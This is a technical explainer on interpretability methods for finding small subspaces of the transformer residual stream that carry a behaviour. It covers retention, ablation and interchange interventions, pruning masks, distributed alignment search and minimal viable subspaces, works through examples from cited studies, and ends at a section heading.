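# Pruning and dictionary methods for isolating small subspaces of the transformer residual stream

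## What does it mean for a small subspace to carry a behaviour?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a long vector of numbers. The network revises these vectors layer by layer, then uses the result to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation in between, including how much of the vector a given behaviour depends on. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 4,096 numbers per token at every layer and uses them for everything it can do, from grammar to arithmetic. If one behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject, depends on only a few dimensions of this 4,096-dimensional space, researchers can study those dimensions and ignore the rest. But "depends on" has several meanings, and a small subspace can pass one test of dependence and fail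 another.

### The residual stream

The vector that runs through the layers has the name residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it the centre of their account of transformers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. In the field's vocabulary both blocks "read" the stream, which means that they multiply it by a matrix, and "write" to it, which means that they add their output back in. Neither block replaces the stream. After layer ℓ it is therefore a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

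h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and every other term is the output of one block. At the end, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Because that step is linear too, the score splits into one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. All this leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each read. For a fixed input it comes close to multiplication by a constant, and most analyses treat it so.

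What a block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block adds its negative. Layers can therefore pass information to much later layers, and they can keep different pieces of information separate by writing them to different subspaces. Elhage and colleagues point out that each attention head works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. It is less clear how much heads in trained models do this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the heads in one layer of a small model and found a weak tendency to read from distinct subspaces and to write to slightly less distinct ones.

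*Talking Heads* describes a small shared channel in GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace of its activations that indexes the items of a list by position. Later layers use it to pick out the right item. When a prompt has many items, they crowd the subspace and the model has trouble copying the correct one.

### Why a feature need not sit on one coordinate

The 4,096 numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything individually. In the hidden layer of an MLP, there is some reason to hope that each number has its own meaning, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but the residual stream has no such step. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes xW₁W₂. Applying any rotation O to the intermediate vector xW₁ and undoing it just before W₂ leaves the output exactly the same. Likewise, if we rotate the residual stream and adjust every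 matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, every coordinate changes but the model behaves as before. A feature (the model's internal representation of some concept) may therefore lie along any direction, with a little of it in each coordinate. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that many features are such directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

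In trained models, some coordinates do stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the layers learned as well as the ordinary one. The outliers were therefore probably caused by Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Later work is consistent with this explanation. In an experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the basis changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, but left the result of plain gradient descent unchanged up to rounding error. The outlier coordinates thus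 seem to be a side effect of training that the computation does not need, so there is no good reason to restrict a search for a behaviour to them.

### Subspaces and projections

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few directions. If none of those directions is a weighted sum of the others, the number of directions is the subspace's rank. For example, a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space is a subspace of rank 2. A basis is the set of directions used to write vectors as coordinates, and the same plane has infinitely many bases.

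A subspace of rank k in a stream of d dimensions can be represented by a matrix U whose columns are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. For a vector h in the stream, Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h inside the subspace. Multiplying these by U gives the d-dimensional vector UUᵀh, which is the orthogonal projection of h, the point of the subspace nearest to h. The remainder, (I − UUᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, is perpendicular to the subspace.

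Whether two directions in the residual stream are perpendicular depends partly on a convention, the choice of coordinates. Without normalisation, the model would behave the same after any invertible linear change to the stream, including one that stretches some directions and alters the angles between them, provided that the model's matrices changed to match. Normalisation depends on the vector's length, so it narrows that freedom to rotations. Angles in the residual stream therefore mean something, but less than a drawing of two arrows suggests.

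### Retention, ablation and interchange

With a projection in hand, a researcher can intervene on the model in the middle of its computation and let the remaining layers run on the altered state. Retention keeps what lies in the subspace and sets everything else to a reference value m:

h → m + UUᵀ(h − m)

Ablation does the opposite:

h → m + (I − UUᵀ)(h − m)

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, use exactly this pair, and apply it at every token position of the chosen layer.

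An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The model runs on a source input, and the researcher stores its state h_s. Then the model runs on a base input, and its state h_b receives the source's value inside the subspace only:

h_b → h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

P has the same role here as U above. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the idea by copying part of the model's state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. For a single direction v, their formula is act_B + (p_A − p_B)v, where p_A and p_B are the coordinates of the two states along v, and this is the rank-1 case of the formula above. Researchers also call the operation activation patching, and sometimes resample ablation or causal tracing. If P spans the whole space, the result is h_s,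 and the operation is whole-state patching.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and equals (2, 1, 4) on some input. A later layer computes its output with the readout vector (1, 1, 0), so it adds coordinates 1 and 2, ignores coordinate 3, and outputs 3. Let the reference value be zero.

Now take the single direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The coordinate of the state along u is (2 + 1)/√2, and multiplying that by u gives the retained state, (1.5, 1.5, 0). Its output is still 3, although both numbers that the readout adds have changed. Ablation leaves (0.5, −0.5, 4), whose output is 0, so the readout's entire output comes from one dimension of the three-dimensional state.

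A search that may only keep or drop whole coordinates gets a different answer.

| Subspace | Rank | Retained state | Output | Ablated state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 3 | (0.5, −0.5, 4) | 0 |
| coordinate 1 | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 4) | 1 |
| coordinate 2 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 4) | 2 |
| coordinates 1 and 2 | 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (0, 0, 4) | 0 |

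The smallest subspace that keeps the output at 3 has rank 2 in the original basis and rank 1 in a rotated basis, so "smallest" is only defined relative to the bases the search may use. The gap is one dimension with three coordinates, but it can be very large with 4,096, because a randomly chosen direction has a nonzero component along practically every coordinate. A search over coordinates would have to keep most of them to preserve that one direction.

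The example is also a little too easy, because a single linear readout depends only on its own direction. In a real model, a middle layer is followed by a long nonlinear computation with many readouts at every token position, and there is no guarantee that any small subspace will be enough. The end of the network is roughly as simple as the example. If the model has to choose between two answers, the difference between their scores is one linear readout of the final state, so one direction is enough to fix the choice. Finding a tiny subspace halfway through the network therefore reveals more about how the model works than finding one just before the output.

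### The reference value

The simplest reference value is zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses it to delete a direction entirely. But setting part of a state to zero may produce a state unlike any that occurred in training. The common alternative is the mean state over some set of texts. A third choice is a counterfactual value, taken from the model's state on another specific input.

The choice of reference can change the result. If the mean state is (1, 1, 4), ablating u in the earlier state (2, 1, 4) with the mean as reference gives (1.5, 0.5, 4) and an output of 2, where the zero reference gave 0. Retention also changes, because keeping only coordinate 1 and setting the others to their means gives (2, 1, 4) again, with the full output of 3. In the original basis, one coordinate is now enough, where two were needed with the zero reference. Coordinate 2 still matters to the readout,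 but its value on this input equals its mean, so setting it to the mean leaves it unchanged.

The choice of texts for the mean therefore matters. Kean and Boix-Adsera average over a neutral corpus that shares nothing with any of their tasks. If they had averaged over their own logic problems, the mean would have contained whatever those problems have in common, such as the request for a verdict on an argument, and the subspace would not have had to carry it.

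Whether neurons appear to carry a behaviour sometimes depends on the values used to replace their activations. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified neurons in BERT, an older language model, from which a simple classifier could tell human text from machine text. Setting those neurons to their mean lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, about as much as doing the same to random neurons. Replacing their values with those from a donor text changed the classification of human-written texts 10 to 16 times as often as doing so with random neurons. The paper attributes the weak result to mean ablation pushing activations outside the range the model normally produces, so it treats that result as a lower bound.

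An interchange intervention is retention with a counterfactual reference. The retention formula becomes the interchange formula when h is the source state and m is the base state. The base run supplies everything the two inputs share, so the subspace has to carry only the difference between them.

### Sufficient, necessary, selective

A subspace is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when the model retains only that subspace. It is necessary if ablating it makes the behaviour fail. It is selective if intervening on it changes the target behaviour but not others. A behaviour can partly survive, so measuring it requires a scale. Kean and Boix-Adsera rescale accuracy so that 1 is the untouched model's accuracy and 0 is the accuracy of guessing.

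Papers test sufficiency in different ways. Barez and colleagues define it in much the same words, but test it by patching states from a clean run into a corrupted one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) likewise swaps activations between sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and counts a component as sufficient if the swap pulls the verb towards the other sentence's form. It uses this test because it is hard to say what "everything else" is for a circuit made of model components. A subspace has a well-defined remainder, so both tests can be used on it. Retention around a neutral mean is harder to pass because the subspace gets so little help from the rest of the state.

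A subspace that passes one of these tests may fail the others. Suppose the three-coordinate model produces a "yes" only when its output exceeds 2.5, with zero again as the reference. Ablating coordinate 1 lowers the output to 1, which removes the "yes", so coordinate 1 is necessary. Keeping only coordinate 1 gives an output of 2, which is still too low, so it is not sufficient.

Redundancy produces the opposite case, in which a subspace is sufficient but not necessary. Jiang considers a state (y, y), where the model has written the same quantity twice. Suppose y is positive or negative, and the model answers with the sign of the sum. Either copy alone gives the same answer, so neither is necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) makes the corresponding point about circuits, where a component may affect the behaviour only once the main circuit is gone, so ablating that component in the intact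 model has no effect.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images, using cases where it answered wrongly when given only a grey picture. For questions whose answer was a capital city, the researchers put components tied to the country back into the grey-picture run and recovered about 85% of the answers. Replacing those components in the original run seldom changed the answer, and they were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples.

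The whole residual stream is sufficient and necessary for everything the model does, but it is not selective for any behaviour. A subspace can also be selective without being sufficient. If a second task in the three-coordinate model reads coordinate 3, ablating coordinate 1 spoils the "yes" and leaves the second task unchanged, even though coordinate 1 is not sufficient for the "yes". Selectivity does not require necessity either. In the state (y, y), suppose the base has y = 1 and the source has y = −2. Swapping only the first copy changes the state to (−2, 1) and flips the answer, while a task that reads neither copy is unaffected. That copy is not necessary, because ablating it would not have changed the answer.

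Selectivity also depends on which other behaviours one tests. Kean and Boix-Adsera check their logic subspace against tasks such as word recall, factual questions and multiplication. Most of these control tasks use the same answer labels as the logic problems, 1 and 2, so the subspace could merely encode the link between a verdict and a digit. To address this, they repeat the factual questions with A and B as the labels.

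A sufficient subspace need not be minimal, since it stays sufficient when useless directions are added, and *Bigram Subnetworks* treats minimality as independent of both sufficiency and necessity. Rank is a natural measure of size, but a drop in performance after a rank-k ablation needs a baseline, because deleting any k directions lowers performance somewhat. Jiang compares each result with those for random subspaces of the same rank.

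### Superposition, and two ways to search

The residual stream seems to have too few dimensions for everything the model writes to it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has, by a 2021 estimate from Elhage and colleagues. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, two of them typically have an inner product of about 1/64 in absolute value, so reading one feature picks up little of another, and the total interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues warn that superposition remains a hypothesis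 for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, the usual evidence for it, can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. If the hypothesis holds, no small subspace belongs to one feature alone. Ablating the subspace for one feature also removes a small part of many others, and retaining it keeps a small part of them.

Researchers look for small subspaces in two ways. Pruning starts from one behaviour and removes as much of the stream as possible while preserving that behaviour, usually by learning a subspace or a mask (a list of on-off switches) with the model's weights frozen. Dictionary decomposition starts from the activations rather than a behaviour. It trains a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned list. Researchers then identify which of those directions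 a behaviour needs. The tests of sufficiency and necessity apply to dictionaries with little change. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests sufficiency by running the model on the rebuilt state alone. To test necessity, it sets the rebuilt part to its mean and keeps the part the dictionary failed to rebuild.

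## How does pruning find a small subspace?

Suppose a researcher has chosen a basis for the residual stream and wants the fewest basis directions that keep a behaviour intact. The obvious method is to try every subset, but 4,096 directions have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets, a number of 1,234 digits. Pruning methods train a mask instead. Each direction v_i gets a switch z_i, which may take any value from 0 to 1 during training, and the state becomes

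h → m + Σ z_i v_i v_iᵀ(h − m)

where m is the reference value, as before. When every switch is exactly 0 or 1, this is the retention formula for the subspace that the open directions span, or the interchange formula if h is a source state and m a base state. Gradient descent changes only the switches, and it minimises

task loss + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n).

The task loss is high when the altered model gives the wrong output, and λ is the penalty for keeping one more direction. After training, the researcher rounds each switch to 0 or 1 and counts the 1s.

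### From tokens to model components

Learned masks of this kind first served to find out which words of an input a model needs. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, gave each token a switch, replaced every switched-off token with a baseline vector, and looked for the fewest open switches that keep the output close to the original:

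minimise the number of nonzero z_i, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ ε

Here y is the original output, ŷ is the output on the masked input, and D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The researcher fixes the tolerance ε in advance. The baseline vector is also trained, because setting a token to zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. A second version puts the switches on the hidden states of one layer, where each switch keeps or removes the whole state at one token position.

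Gradient descent has trouble minimizing the number of open switches because the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Moving a switch from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, leaves the count unchanged. De Cao and colleagues therefore draw each switch at random from the Hard Concrete distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1 smoothly but also produces exact zeros with some probability. The expected count changes smoothly with these probabilities, so training can adjust them by gradient descent. The exact zeros are useful because a switch at 0.01 still lets through a faint copy of the token, which later layers could amplify.

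On a small sentiment classifier, De Cao and colleagues could compare learned masks with the smallest possible ones, found by exact search. The two agreed fairly well token by token, with 81% precision and 86% recall, but the learned masks were optimal for only about a third of the sentences. REINFORCE, an older way of training random switches, found optimal masks for 9%. The size of a learned mask is therefore an upper bound on the number of directions the behaviour needs in that basis.

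Even an exact minimum can mislead because of what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias, where parts of the input look unnecessary only because the answer is already known. Their example is a network that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Exact search keeps a single 8, which is enough to preserve a "yes", and discards everything else. But the network answers over 99% of test cases correctly, which it could not do without counting both digits. To avoid this bias, their method predicts the mask from the network's own hidden states, so it drops a token only if those states already indicate that the token is irrelevant. Searches for subspaces usually guard against the bias more simply, by training one mask for a whole set of prompts, so that directions that happen to give the right answer on a single prompt do little to lower the loss.

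A shared mask can still select the wrong part of the model if the training objective doesn't constrain it enough. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in LLaMA-13B, as described in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. Their prompts assign two-digit values to the variables x and y, then ask for a sum or a difference. They wanted to find the components that copy the value of x to the last token, before the model does any arithmetic with it. They gave each of the 1,640 attention heads and MLPs a switch that mixed its activation on the original prompt with its activation on an alternate prompt.

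Each training example was a triple of an original prompt, an alternate prompt, and the answer the model should give after the swap. Davies and colleagues call a set of these triples a desideratum, and they used two. In the first, the alternate prompt has a different x, and the answer should change to match it. The second adds a selectivity test to the training loss. Its alternate prompt has a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, and the answer should stay the same because copying x does not depend on the operation.

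| Mask trained on | Different x (+, −) | Different operation (+, −) | Different x (×) | Different operation (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patching | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| first desideratum only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

Both masks contain ten components, and the percentages are the share of held-out problems with a correct first digit. Training with only the first desideratum selected ten MLPs, mostly late in the network. Davies and colleagues suspect that these MLPs write the finished result, so swapping them changes the answer no matter why the prompts differ. Training with both desiderata selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the network, and one MLP. This second mask also worked for multiplication, which was not used in training. That is good evidence that its components handle the value of x and not some by-product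 of addition.

Davies and colleagues use a simpler mask than the one with random switches. Training clamps each mask value between 0 and 1, and a penalty favours fully patching a few components over slightly patching many. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 at the end had little effect on accuracy, which they attribute to the penalty.

### Which directions get the switches?

To find a subspace, pruning has to switch directions on or off instead of components, and someone has to choose those directions first. Using the raw coordinates as the directions requires no computation, but preserving a single feature may mean keeping most of them.

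The usual alternative takes the directions from the activations. A researcher collects the stream's state on a few hundred inputs, stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition (SVD). This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the collected states extend along them. Subtracting the mean state first gives the principal components instead. Since n states span at most n dimensions, the mask needs at most n switches, however wide the stream is.

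A mask has an advantage over simply keeping the top few components because the largest components are not necessarily the most important, and a mask can keep the 300th while dropping the first. But it cannot rotate the directions, so a variable that lies at 45 degrees between two singular vectors still counts as two dimensions. The basis also depends on the inputs, so it omits any direction along which the collected states do not vary, even if that direction matters on other text.

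A third basis comes from the model's weights and needs no data. *Talking Heads* applies it to GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions and whose attention heads each work in 64. The matrix that determines what a head copies into the stream has 768 rows and 768 columns but a rank of only 64. SVD splits it into 64 pieces of rank 1, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. To find out which pieces matter for a later head, the study uses a composition score from Elhage and colleagues:

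CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the first matrix writes into directions that the second one reads. The score was mostly noise between whole heads, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. It was much clearer between a single piece of one head and a later head. One piece of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average piece of that head.

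Earlier work had shown that inhibition heads lower a later head's attention to a repeated name. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", they lower its attention to John, and the later head then copies Mary. Deleting one high-scoring piece from one inhibition head generally reduced the later head's preference for Mary's position by 7 to 14%, although it made little difference for one of the four heads. The signal was about position. When the researchers replaced a head's output with a large multiple of the piece's output direction, the sign of the multiple determined whether the first or second name was suppressed, regardless of which names they were.

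Patching these directions between near-identical sentences reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 97.5% on average, leaving them almost tied, and flipped the answer in 35% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had trained a single direction by gradient descent for the same task, which reduced the difference by 111.5% and flipped the answer in 45.1% of cases. The trained direction has a bigger effect, but part of such an effect can come from a route the model does not normally use.

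One direction was not enough when there were more than two candidates. *Talking Heads* tests this on prompts that list between 3 and 20 objects, repeat all but one in a different order, and require the missing one. The researchers took the top piece from each of three inhibition components, which together span the three-dimensional indexing subspace, and ran the model with the state set to points on a grid in that subspace. Different regions made the later head attend to different positions in the list, but the regions became small and fragmented from about nine or ten objects. Setting the state to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Because the intervention uses the position of the right answer, the gain measures how much control the subspace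 has but does not provide a way to improve the model.

Weight directions have two drawbacks. The study chose its heads from a circuit that others had mapped in detail, and few models have been studied that closely. Scoring what a head attends to also requires multiplying two of its matrices directly, which is impossible when a model rotates the vectors by token position in between. Most current open models do this, including the Llama and Qwen families. For large models, researchers have mostly used activations instead.

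### Belief tracking, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, learned a mask over singular vectors of activations in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, to study how the model tracks what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. It answers 95.7% of these questions correctly, and the analysis excludes the rest.

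The hypothesis is that the model first sends a pointer to the end of the prompt, rather than the word "coffee" itself. The pointer encodes whether the answer is the first or the second drink in the story, and the model later uses it to fetch the word, which the study calls the payload. Pointer and payload are both causal variables, which are quantities in a hypothesised algorithm that some subspace is supposed to encode. Prakash and colleagues credit earlier work by Qin Dai and colleagues (2024) with using principal components to find a subspace that encodes order, and with changing which attribute a model assigns to an entity by editing states along those directions.

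A suitable pair of stories can distinguish the payload from the pointer. In the original story, the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the counterfactual story, the characters and objects swap places and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is tea, the first drink. If an intervention copies the payload from the counterfactual run into the original run, the model should answer "tea". If it copies the pointer, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either story.

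The researchers first patched the whole state at the last token, one layer at a time, on 80 pairs of stories. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", and patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea". In both ranges, the interchange intervention accuracy (the share of interventions after which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts) was about 1.0. So the last token carries the pointer first, and the model replaces it with the payload between layers 52 and 56.

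This fixes the layer and the token but not the subspace. For that, the method has five steps.

1. Run the model on 500 samples, store the state at the chosen layer and token, and compute the singular vectors. These form the columns of a matrix V, with at most 500 columns.
2. Give each column a switch z_i and multiply the column by it. Call the result V_z.
3. Form the matrix W = V_z V_zᵀ. With switches at 0 and 1, it projects onto the open directions.
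4. Replace the original state h_o with W h_c + (I − W) h_o, where h_c is the state from the counterfactual run, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Adjust the switches to minimise −logit(target) + λ Σ z_i. The logit is a word's score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and the target is "beer" for the pointer and "tea" for the payload.

The researchers trained for one pass over 80 pairs, in batches of 4, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. They clamped the switches to the range from 0 to 1 after every step, rounded them for evaluation, and kept another 80 pairs for validation.

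The pointer needed 20 directions and the payload 33, or 0.24% and 0.40% of the residual stream's dimensions. These are 4% and 6.6% of the 500 candidate directions, which is the fairer comparison because the choice of basis had already excluded more than 90% of the space before training began.

With these settings, rounding also matters more than one might expect. One pass over 80 pairs in batches of 4 is 20 steps, and Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate at each step, so a switch moves at most about 0.2 in total. Unless it starts within that distance of 0.5, it rounds to the same value as before training. Each switch also multiplies its column in both copies of V_z, so a switch at 0.6 moves the state only 36% of the way along its direction (0.6 squared), but rounding makes this a full swap. The intervention in the evaluation can therefore be quite different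 from the one in training, and only testing on the validation pairs can show whether the rounded subspace works.

The loss falls as the target word's score rises, regardless of the other words' scores. A direction that raises the scores of "beer" and "coffee" equally therefore lowers the loss without favoring "beer" over "coffee", so it can end up in the subspace and inflate the count. De Cao and colleagues compare whole output distributions, and Davies and colleagues use the difference between two answers' scores. Either method would exclude such a direction.

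On BigToM, a set of more natural stories about belief, whole-state patching found the pointer and payload in nearly the same layers as on the first dataset, but the subspaces that encoded them at the last token differed significantly. The 20 dimensions therefore encode the pointer on one kind of prompt. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same sequence of pointer and payload under whole-state patching, but Prakash and colleagues did not search for subspaces in either model because they lacked the computing power.

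### What the penalty decides

The ranks of 20 and 33 also depend on λ. Take three directions that add 3.0, 0.5 and 0.1 to the target logit when their switches are open, and suppose that the contributions simply add up. Apart from a constant, the loss is

−(3.0z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.1z₃) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃).

We can consider each switch separately. Opening a switch lowers the loss by its contribution and raises the loss by λ, so the switch ends up open exactly when its contribution exceeds λ.

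| λ | Directions that survive | Rank | Logit kept | Share of the full 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 3.0 and 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 0.05 | all three | 3 | 3.6 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so two papers that report ranks of 1 and 3 may have studied the same behaviour with different values of λ. One solution is to train masks at many values of λ and see where performance drops. Davies and colleagues did this and found that about ten components was the smallest number that did well on both of their tests. Another is to fix the acceptable loss of performance and adjust λ during training to meet it, as De Cao and colleagues do with their tolerance ε. In the example, requiring the subspace to keep 90% of the logit gives a rank of 2. Any search for a minimal viable subspace, the smallest one that preserves a behaviour, needs a threshold like this.

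In a real network, the effect of one direction can depend on which others are kept. Suppose two directions together contribute 3z₁z₂ to the logit, so that neither has any effect without the other, and let λ be 0.5. Opening both switches is worthwhile because it adds 3 to the logit and only 1 to the penalty. But if both start at 0.1, opening either one slightly raises the logit at a rate of only 0.3, which is less than the penalty rate of 0.5, so gradient descent closes both. If both start at the same value above 1/6, it opens both. The outcome depends on the starting point as well as on λ, which is another reason to train several masks and compare them.

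The choice of basis also matters here. If the target logit is a single linear readout of the state, a basis vector along that readout accounts for all 3.6 by itself, and the mask preserves all of it even at λ = 1.

### Learning the directions as well

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the basis. In the summary by Prakash and colleagues, it finds an orthogonal matrix by gradient descent. Such a matrix R rotates the state, possibly with a reflection, without changing any lengths or angles. DAS rotates the source state and the base state, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

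h_new = Rᵀ(M R h_s + (I − M) R h_b)

M is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. If P has the first k rows of R as its columns, the formula reduces to h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), the interchange intervention from before. The only difference from a mask is that P can now span any k-dimensional subspace. The objective is

minimise −Σ log p(y* | base input, h_new)

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and y* is the output that the hypothesised algorithm gives when the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm. The model stays frozen, as with a mask, and interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs measures the result.

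An ordinary gradient step generally leaves R no longer orthogonal, so that it stretches some directions. The standard solution is to train a different matrix and compute R from it. If A is any matrix with Aᵀ = −A, its matrix exponential exp(A) is orthogonal, because exp(A) exp(A)ᵀ = exp(A) exp(−A) = I. In two dimensions, A has one free number θ, and exp(A) is the rotation by the angle θ. Gradient descent can change A in any way that keeps Aᵀ = −A, and R = exp(A) stays orthogonal. Another option is to take an ordinary step on R and then make its columns orthonormal again.

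DAS needs a lot of supervision. The researcher must write an algorithm with named variables, construct pairs of inputs, work out the correct output for each swap, and choose a layer, a token position and k. The belief-tracking study needed almost all of this too, but its mask had at most 500 numbers to learn, while a 20-dimensional subspace of the same stream takes about 164,000 (8,192 × 20) to specify. The extra parameters make it easier to overfit a small set of pairs, so held-out tests matter more. Benchmarks with known variables now compare masks and DAS directly.

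In its original form, DAS leaves the choice of k to trial and error. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), learns k together with the rotation. Since R may put any direction first, there is no need for a separate switch on every coordinate, and one movable boundary is enough. In the simplest version, coordinate j gets the weight

σ((b − j)/β)

where σ is the logistic function, b is the learned boundary, and β is a temperature that training gradually lowers. With b = 20 and β = 2, coordinate 18 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 22 a weight of 0.27, so the boundary is soft and gradients can move it. With β = 0.1 the weights are practically 1 and 0, and k can be read off. Because k is unknown at the start, the method has to train the full rotation, which for a stream of 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million entries.

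Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. The task was to say "yes" if a price lies between two limits and "no" otherwise. One hypothesised algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. Suppose the base prompt has limits of $2 and $3 and a price of $3.50, which passes the lower check and fails the upper one. The source prompt has limits of $5 and $7 and a price of $4, which fails the lower check and passes the upper one. The correct answer to both prompts is "no". If the intervention copies only the result of the upper check from the source run into the base run, both checks are true and the answer should become "yes".

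In pairs like this one, the labels limit the size of the subspace. A subspace large enough to contain both checks would copy both results, and the model would answer "no", as it does for the source prompt. When the algorithm has only one variable and a whole-state swap already gives the predicted output, the labels set no such limit, and the objective doesn't favour a small k unless the researcher adds a penalty on the boundary.

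The study found that the two-check algorithm matched Alpaca's behaviour well, even when the researchers changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. Two rival algorithms fitted less well, one based on the distance of the price from the midpoint of the range and one that treats the pair of limits as a single variable. This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because the same search for a rotation was available to DAS for each algorithm. Alpaca was also unusually large for this kind of analysis in 2023. Davies and colleagues note that DAS and Boundless DAS were meant to account for a model's whole computation on one task, while their own masks were meant to find a step that several tasks share.

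## How few dimensions can a behaviour need?

Kean and Boix-Adsera look for small subspaces without the hypothesised algorithm that distributed alignment search requires. Given a task and a layer, their method searches for what they call a minimal viable subspace (MVS), the lowest-rank subspace that lets the model still perform the task after losing everything else at that layer. In the middle layers of two open models, judging whether a short argument is valid needed only one or two of about 4,000 dimensions.

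### The search

For a given rank k, the search trains the matrix U in the retention formula, which it applies at every token position around the mean state m of a neutral corpus. The training loss compares the resulting next-token probabilities q with the intact model's probabilities p, at the last token of the prompt:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the search preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

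The columns of U must stay perpendicular, so gradient descent updates a second, unconstrained matrix V, and a QR decomposition turns V into U. The decomposition takes the columns of V in order, subtracts from each one its components along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. U and V span the same subspace.

1. Choose a layer and a rank k, and compute the mean m over all token positions of the neutral corpus.
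2. Start V at random inside the span of the layer's 2,048 leading principal components.
3. Run 16 prompts, compute U from V, retain the subspace, and use Adam to adjust V so that the KL divergence falls. Repeat this 1,600 times with the model's weights frozen.
4. Measure how accurately the altered model does the task on held-out prompts.
5. Repeat for other ranks and other layers.

The researcher fixes the rank for each run instead of using a penalty λ, then picks the smallest rank that works. Kean and Boix-Adsera did this at 15 depths in each of two models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers, width 4,096) and Google's Gemma-4-12B (48 layers, width 3,840). Both models ran in non-thinking mode, answering without first writing out their reasoning.

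### The logic experiment

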